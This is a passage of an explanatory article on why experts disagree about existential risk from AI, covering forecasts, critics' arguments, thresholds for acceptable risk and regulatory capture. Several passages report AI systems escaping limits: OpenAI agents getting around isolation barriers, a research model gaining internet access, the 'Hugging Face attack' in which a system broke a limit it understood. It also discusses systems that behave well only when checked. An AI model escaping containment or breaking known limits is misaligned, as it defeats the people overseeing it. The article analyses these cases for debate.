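Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the risk at 0%. Taken literally, that means no evidence could change his mind, so he probably means that the risk is not worth worrying about.

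Hubinger's figure is further from the tournament's than it looks, because his 10% covers only ten years, while the superforecasters' 0.38% covered about 78. Spread evenly, those are about 1% and 0.005% a year, so Hubinger's annual risk is about 200 times as high. The four years of rapid progress between the two estimates are unlikely to explain such a difference alone, since assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate only about fourfold in the post-tournament survey.

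Hubinger and Nanda work on AI safety and know the systems well, but people who think a problem is serious are more likely to choose to work on it. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat one insider's estimate as a measurement of the risk.

### Why do experts disagree so much?

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control.

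Many participants did not know the arguments well. Although most had studied or published in the field, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Being worried could also cause people to read more about safety. Field tested the explanation more directly by asking participants to read a short passage, randomly chosen from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters spent months hearing the arguments from experts and remained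 unconvinced. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and few of the participants worked on safety.

Most participants (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible if someone thinks the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

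Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into separate claims, then looked for where the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk diverged. The guests rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time. They differed over how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. These questions are close to the premises on which Carlsmith's calculation depends most. However, podcast guests are a small and unusual group, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

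The Forecasting Research Institute had tried to settle such differences through person-to-person debate. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. According to Koçak and colleagues, that kind of intensive work still produced little agreement.

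### Should such numbers guide policy?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities should not guide policy because nobody can test them. On this view, a figure such as 3% is a guess that looks more precise than it is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but extinction by AI has no earlier cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability.

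Waiting will do little to settle which forecast is better. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance that humanity survives to 2100, and the experts' figure implies 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve every few months, but that record is weak evidence of whether they can tell a risk of 1 in 30 from one of 1 in 300.

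People's answers also depend heavily on how a question presents probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment, run alongside the tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. An employee of the Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The effect on experts is probably smaller, because they are more used to probabilities and had usually thought about the subject before, but nobody knew how much smaller when the Institute published its results.

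The objection does not apply to all forecasting. Narayanan co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose purpose was to collect precise forecasts that events could prove wrong. The 2022 tournament also included such forecasts. For example, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%, which turned out to be far too low.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide something, and any decision assumes that the risk is above or below some level. In a world of 8 billion people, a safety rule that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would save 24 million lives on average if the risk were 3%, about 3 million if it were 0.38%, and 4,000 if it were 0.0005%, the lowest estimate for the coming century in Hadshar's comparison. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the risk is small, even without naming a figure. Stating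 the assumption lets other people challenge it. Grace and colleagues similarly call educated guesses unreliable but unavoidable.

This reply shows that policymakers cannot avoid judging probabilities, but it does not make any particular estimate trustworthy. The minister's decision implies only that the probability falls within some range. If the rule is worth adopting at both 0.38% and 3%, the minister does not need to choose between those estimates. If it is worth adopting only above 10%, the case for it depends on estimates that most surveyed experts and forecasters do not accept, and the minister would need better evidence than a poll.

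The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. The experts still gave the most to AI, but the superforecasters gave more to preventing nuclear war than to AI.

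## Why do critics reject the argument?

Critics reject different parts of the argument. Some expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to stay in control. Others think AI will struggle to improve itself, or that current methods cannot produce human-level ability. Still others call the scenarios contradictory or too speculative to act on. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the broadest claims about what current methods cannot do, but much weaker evidence on how fast society will change or whether ordinary safeguards would work.

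### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have very large effects. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

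Some critics separate inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it and getting people to rely on them. Invention can be fast while the other steps stay slow. Factory owners at first gained little from electricity, and its benefits were hard to find in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

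Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. If companies and governments hand over important work this slowly, they will see many small failures before any AI system has enough power to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises about failed correction would then look less likely.

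*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt software for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. The group's own scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

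Economic data have so far fitted the view that AI adoption will be slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite average growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer's own tests, and an unreleased research model ran most of the agents. Slow adoption gives little protection against harm a system causes before release. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

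### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for focusing on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, so the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

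Some critics expect AI acting alone to have a large advantage in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict, for instance, that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, familiar engineering methods could control it. Operators could give each system only the access it needs, install automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones.

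The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of possible skill should be the human level. In 1980, just before Tetlock began the research that identified superforecasters, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The group also rejects the objection that "superintelligence" is too vague to discuss, arguing that size has many dimensions too, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. It accepts that engineering controls would help while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against a far more capable opponent. It points out that even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security has to worry about whether its own staff are spies.

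Much of the dispute depends on how many tasks resemble chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person working with a program can hardly do better than copy its moves. In such tasks, people using AI have no advantage over AI alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around barriers that were supposed to isolate them. This supports each side in part, because it suggests that better ordinary security would have helped but also shows that a leading company did not have it in place.

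Narayanan took up the question again in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He also said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome, and Narayanan differs from them mainly in thinking that politics and policy can prevent it.

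### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, than restrict who may have powerful AI. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Effective restrictions would have to cover those models too, and perhaps the publication of research.

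Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have been far better at this than unaided people for years and are free to download, yet they became a standard defence because defenders use them too. For biology, the two recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

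Resilience works best against disasters that people survive and learn from. Worms on the early internet did billions of dollars of damage, and security improved afterwards. If an AI system permanently took control, people would have no chance to improve their defences, so the case for relying on resilience depends on this outcome being very unlikely or on earlier defences stopping it. Resilience also has to be built in advance, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on it as underwhelming, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

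The two approaches are partly compatible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Their objection is strongest against a policy of spending years trying to contain AI while neglecting what would happen if containment failed.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing AI in stronger terms than before. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace, but they now also want to remove some of the obstacles, for example by making drug trials faster. Success would bring benefits sooner but also shorten the delay that gives society time to adapt.

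### Do good ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further advance takes more effort. The standard example is computer chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that enormous growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as playing chess and forecasting the weather.

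A simple model shows when this would prevent an explosion. Suppose that AI does all AI research, that each doubling of its ability also doubles the speed of the research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The result depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
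| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the first row, the intervals keep shrinking, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. No real process could continue like that, but ability might rise very far before something stopped it. In the last row, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

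The growing difficulty of finding good ideas would rule out an intelligence explosion only if it outpaced the researchers' improvement. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, while the research effort needed to double it rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took roughly 15% more effort than the last, well below the twofold increase needed to rule out an explosion. However, a chip that is twice as dense does not make research twice as fast, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI.

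Thorstad's other main point is that a process with several essential steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. AI research similarly needs experiments, chips and electricity. Even with such bottlenecks, research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work instantly, and the remaining 10% might shrink as well.

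Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the research community could be a bottleneck. The number of machine-learning papers has been doubling in less than two years, but a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump but denies that this is reassuring, because a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like Mount Everest's.

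METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against the view that these obstacles already prevent AI from accelerating its own development, but one doubling is not enough to tell which row of the table applies. AI has done less well in tests of complete research projects. Narayanan's team gave each AI agent a few thousand dollars and a problem from a paper that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answer. The judges had spent months thinking about the problem. Kapoor and colleagues report that, in the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

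AI agents may speed up the parts of research that a computer can check while people remain the bottleneck for choosing good questions. Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion is most persuasive if those choices are essential and hard to automate. Even then, much of Carlsmith's case would hold, because it does not assume such an explosion.

### Could a brilliant machine follow a foolish goal?

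The investor Marc Andreessen and other critics argue that the classic scenario, in which a machine outwits all of humanity and turns the planet into paperclips, is contradictory. They say a machine intelligent enough to do this would surely understand that nobody wants it, yet the scenario requires the machine to be foolish enough to choose that goal.

The reply based on the orthogonality thesis is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. A fraudster, for example, may understand victims' wishes perfectly and use that understanding to rob them. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A more intelligent machine would recognize that making paperclips is a poor way to make people happy, but this would give it a reason to stop only if making people happy were among its goals. The idea resembles the philosopher David Hume's view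 that reason alone cannot supply our ultimate aims.

One exception to the thesis is a system that wanted above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers oppose the thesis because they hold that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would feel some motivation to act on it. If they are right, and if there are moral truths that a machine could grasp, an extremely intelligent machine might be less inclined to pursue extreme aims. This offers little protection, since both conditions are controversial and people often do what they believe to be wrong.

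Orthogonality removes the contradiction, but it shows only that a dangerous goal is possible, not that one is likely. The likelihood depends on how training shapes a model's aims, and Carlsmith and MIRI disagree sharply about that.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical version of the objection, arguing that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This reply works well against stories about machines that misunderstand a wish, but less well against a system that understands the instruction and has learned to behave well only when someone is checking. The Hugging Face attack shows that a capable system can understand a limit and still break it.

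### Can current methods reach human-level ability?

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long argued that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Marcus says that these models are unreliable outside the patterns in their training data and should be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. LeCun says that text teaches a model too little about the physical world, and that models that produce one word at a time cannot plan properly.

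LeCun has supported the point with a calculation. If a model has a probability *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete 100 steps without error about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never, so long chains of reasoning should fail.

A mathematical result from 2026 contradicts this prediction. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By LeCun's formula, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per line would make a correct proof of 76,000 lines practically impossible.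 The formula fails here because it assumes that mistakes are permanent, whereas the model can try again when Lean rejects a faulty step.

Marcus could fairly point out that a language model working with a proof checker is the kind of combination he recommended. That would support his view on design, but it gives little reason to worry less about risk, because Carlsmith's premises concern what AI systems can do, however developers build them.

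A narrower version of the objection still stands. Narayanan argued in July that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at those requiring judgement and creativity. The autumn's proofs make it harder to say that models lack creativity altogether, but mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas no program can check at each step whether an agent is running a hospital well.

Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while measures of reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time and be useful for those. Another might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so nobody could safely leave it unsupervised. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. Unreliability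 limits what people will delegate, but it does not guarantee safety, because an unreliable agent can still do damage and its operators may not foresee where.

Some swings in opinion have had little to do with such evidence. Interest in the idea of AI as a normal technology surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this reaction strange, because one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. A single success should not either, although the mathematical results of 2026 now involve several major problems and more than one company.

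Even if LeCun is right about language models, his objection mainly affects when AI might reach human-level ability. He is trying to develop other methods that could reach it. If that takes decades, researchers will have more time to solve the control problem, but it may still be hard.

### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

Many critics call the scenarios speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, accept that many of the scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for attention to the harms AI was already causing.

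In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied that the editorial had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Hospitals admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be far worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be so harmful that the burden of proof falls mostly on those who want to dismiss it.

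Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. For AI, he suggests using commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide to the highest acceptable risk. The typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about 38,000 times that rate.

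Price anticipates the complaint that estimates of AI risk are ungrounded. He answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely rely on rough expert judgement. The comparison is imperfect because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had data on how it behaved, whereas forecasters of extinction are judging systems that do not yet exist.

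If people apply the principle mechanically, it requires a level of safety that nobody could demonstrate for any new technology. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people is an average loss of 0.00007 lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion to keep the average loss that small. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can demand attention for an absurd threat by claiming that the stakes are large enough.

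Price accepts the difficulty and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the difficulty hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is a good answer for someone who accepts those estimates as roughly right, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks they are worthless. Experts in the field hold both views.

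A low bar for taking risks seriously is also little help when every option could end in disaster. Enforcing a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might require a government powerful enough to become a lasting tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Under Price's rule, the dangers of AI and of restricting it both deserve attention, but the rule doesn't show which is greater. It supports a strong case for research and monitoring, which cost little, and a weaker one for any particular restriction.

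Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. No amount of observation, by contrast, would remove the uncertainty about nuclear war, they say. The AI Futures Project replies that the two risks differ only in degree. It argues that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that a decisive fact, such as one leader's intentions, may exist without anyone knowing it.

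The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to plan for because the prediction rested on unproven assumptions. It acknowledges that other alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Neither example shows whether the alarm about AI is justified. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid until they knew whether it was a threat, and if research can likewise reduce the uncertainty about misalignment, that is a reason to do it.

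### Facts, forecasts and values

To classify these disagreements, Koçak and colleagues sorted the podcast guests' reasons into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values, and paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions. Their language models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk as contradictory, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

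The disputes about extinction and jobs were mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun expects defences to improve as fast as attacks, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a failure of computer security but not from extinction, and he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

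Definitions and values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said its users became less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements. He questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that people want from a relationship, which more data on loneliness would not settle.

By this classification, Thorstad and the AI Futures Project disagree about causes and forecasts, as do LeCun and Yampolskiy. The dispute over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea is partly about definitions, and it shrinks once both sides discuss what AI systems could do. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies another source of confusion, which is that the most dramatic predictions combine a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about its speed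 and scale. A critic can accept that AI is beginning to automate AI research and still reject the prediction that superintelligence will follow within a few years.

Values may play a larger part in critics' rejection of the argument than the podcasts suggest. The guests left unstated about 9% of their factual premises but 42.5% of their value judgements, which the language models had to infer. Human coders checked the extracted reasoning for only a sample of 30 speakers. Price's rule depends on a value judgement about how many false alarms people should accept to avoid missing a real threat.

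## Does warning of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people less worried about the harm AI is already doing, according to experiments with 10,800 participants. The effect on institutions is less certain, because nobody knows what legislators, funders and editors would have done without the warnings. Critics also argue that companies gain by portraying their products as immensely powerful, and that strict safety rules would protect the largest firms from competition. In 2026, company leaders backed a slowdown that could have protected their lead, but OpenAI also paused some of its own training.

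These objections are about the effects of the warnings, so they can apply even if the warnings are true. A true warning can draw attention away from other problems, and a company can profit from it.

### The case against talk of doomsday

In the June 2023 editorial that Price criticised, *Nature*'s editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

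Such critics point to present harms such as biased decisions, false information, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter cite an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They say that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects today.

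The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is known for her work on bias in AI and on the low-paid workers who label its training data. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that she sees the extinction narrative as a diversion, spread by some people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also criticised the ideas behind the narrative, which they trace to overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

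Longtermism gives great weight to future generations because there could be so many of them. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, which can make almost any present harm look small. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on BMJ's medical ethics blog, warns that this kind of catastrophising "sells too well" and makes misinformation and privacy look trivial by comparison. But the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on longtermism, because even a small chance of killing everyone alive today means a very large loss of life on average.

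The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A Lords committee still thought that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The paper also objects that wealthy countries decide which fears take priority, while people in poorer countries bear many of the present harms.

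### What people thought after reading the warnings

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how extinction warnings affect individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

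They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

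The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
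| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made extinction seem more plausible, and in Study 1 they increased concern about what AI could do now. Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if none of the effects were real, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for multiple tests, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

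This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a frightening story makes readers care less about bias or lost jobs. However, participants did not have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to prioritize. Five headlines in one survey are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

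Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction moves too few people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that it had not produced sustained public action, perhaps because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's resignation post later reached a huge audience, though that does not show that a lasting movement has formed.

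### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings of extinction divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

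Policymakers have acted on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected partly that it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. California has since passed a law on frontier AI as well. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

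The evidence on funding and public interest is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023), which found that searches about AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady and that organisations working on them still received money. Growth alone doesn't rule out diversion. If funding for research on bias rose by 10% when it would otherwise have risen by 30%, the field would still have lost out. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

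The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, though they kept chapters on fraud, manipulation and jobs. They say the narrower scope complements other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. This division of labour is reasonable if governments give as much attention to the other assessments, but otherwise it could create the kind of gap that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe.

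Research on news coverage gives the critics some support. Hoes and Gilardi write that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, and they cite a study of British headlines. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study that predates ChatGPT, one participant said that vivid thought experiments make AGI easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. Studies like these describe the stories people tell about AI, but they don't show what reports on bias or labour editors would have published instead.

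Other researchers see the warnings as part of a wider habit of exaggeration about AI. *WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent or able to transform society, from "weak" ones, which describe particular applications. A promise that AI will soon cure most diseases and a warning that it will kill everyone are both strong narratives. Either could draw attention away from a hospital AI tool that works badly for some patients, so ending the talk of extinction would solve only part of the problem.

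### Do companies gain from sounding dangerous?

Warnings that AI might end the world may attract investment by making it sound powerful. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that industries under threat of regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

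Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and fuelling opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that people distrust the industry mainly because it has not yet delivered the benefits it promised. If Baker is right, the warnings have made it harder for Anthropic to build the computing capacity it needs, which would weaken the claim that they are a form of advertising.

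*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a test of sincerity: industry leaders who believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None has done so. OpenAI did pause parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses were costly, but they followed security failures that would raise legal concerns at any company, whether or not its leaders feared extinction.

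The test is also too strict. An executive who expects the danger to come from later systems, and thinks less careful rivals would take over the market, could believe the warning and still keep the company running. That reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to stay in business, so outsiders have good reason to look at what executives do as well as what they say.

### Would strict rules protect the biggest firms?

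Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Safety rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If a required test cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it.

As soon as company leaders began asking for regulation, critics charged that it would protect those companies from competition. When Altman suggested in 2023 that the US government license trusted developers, Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", as The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic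 of trying to lock in its own dominance.

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was using fear to win rules that only it could easily meet. He likened the agency Anthropic wanted to a DMV, the US office where drivers queue for licences. Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies or applied only to the most advanced models. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow.

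Exemptions address the cost to start-ups but not the effect on open models, which anyone can download. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. There is a safety reason to be stricter about releasing open models, because developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But stricter rules would also hurt some of Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps on its own computers.

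### The slowdown proposal and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the essay's three proposals: outside evaluators working at every frontier AI company, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day.

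Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wants regulation too, but does not trust the industry to design it.

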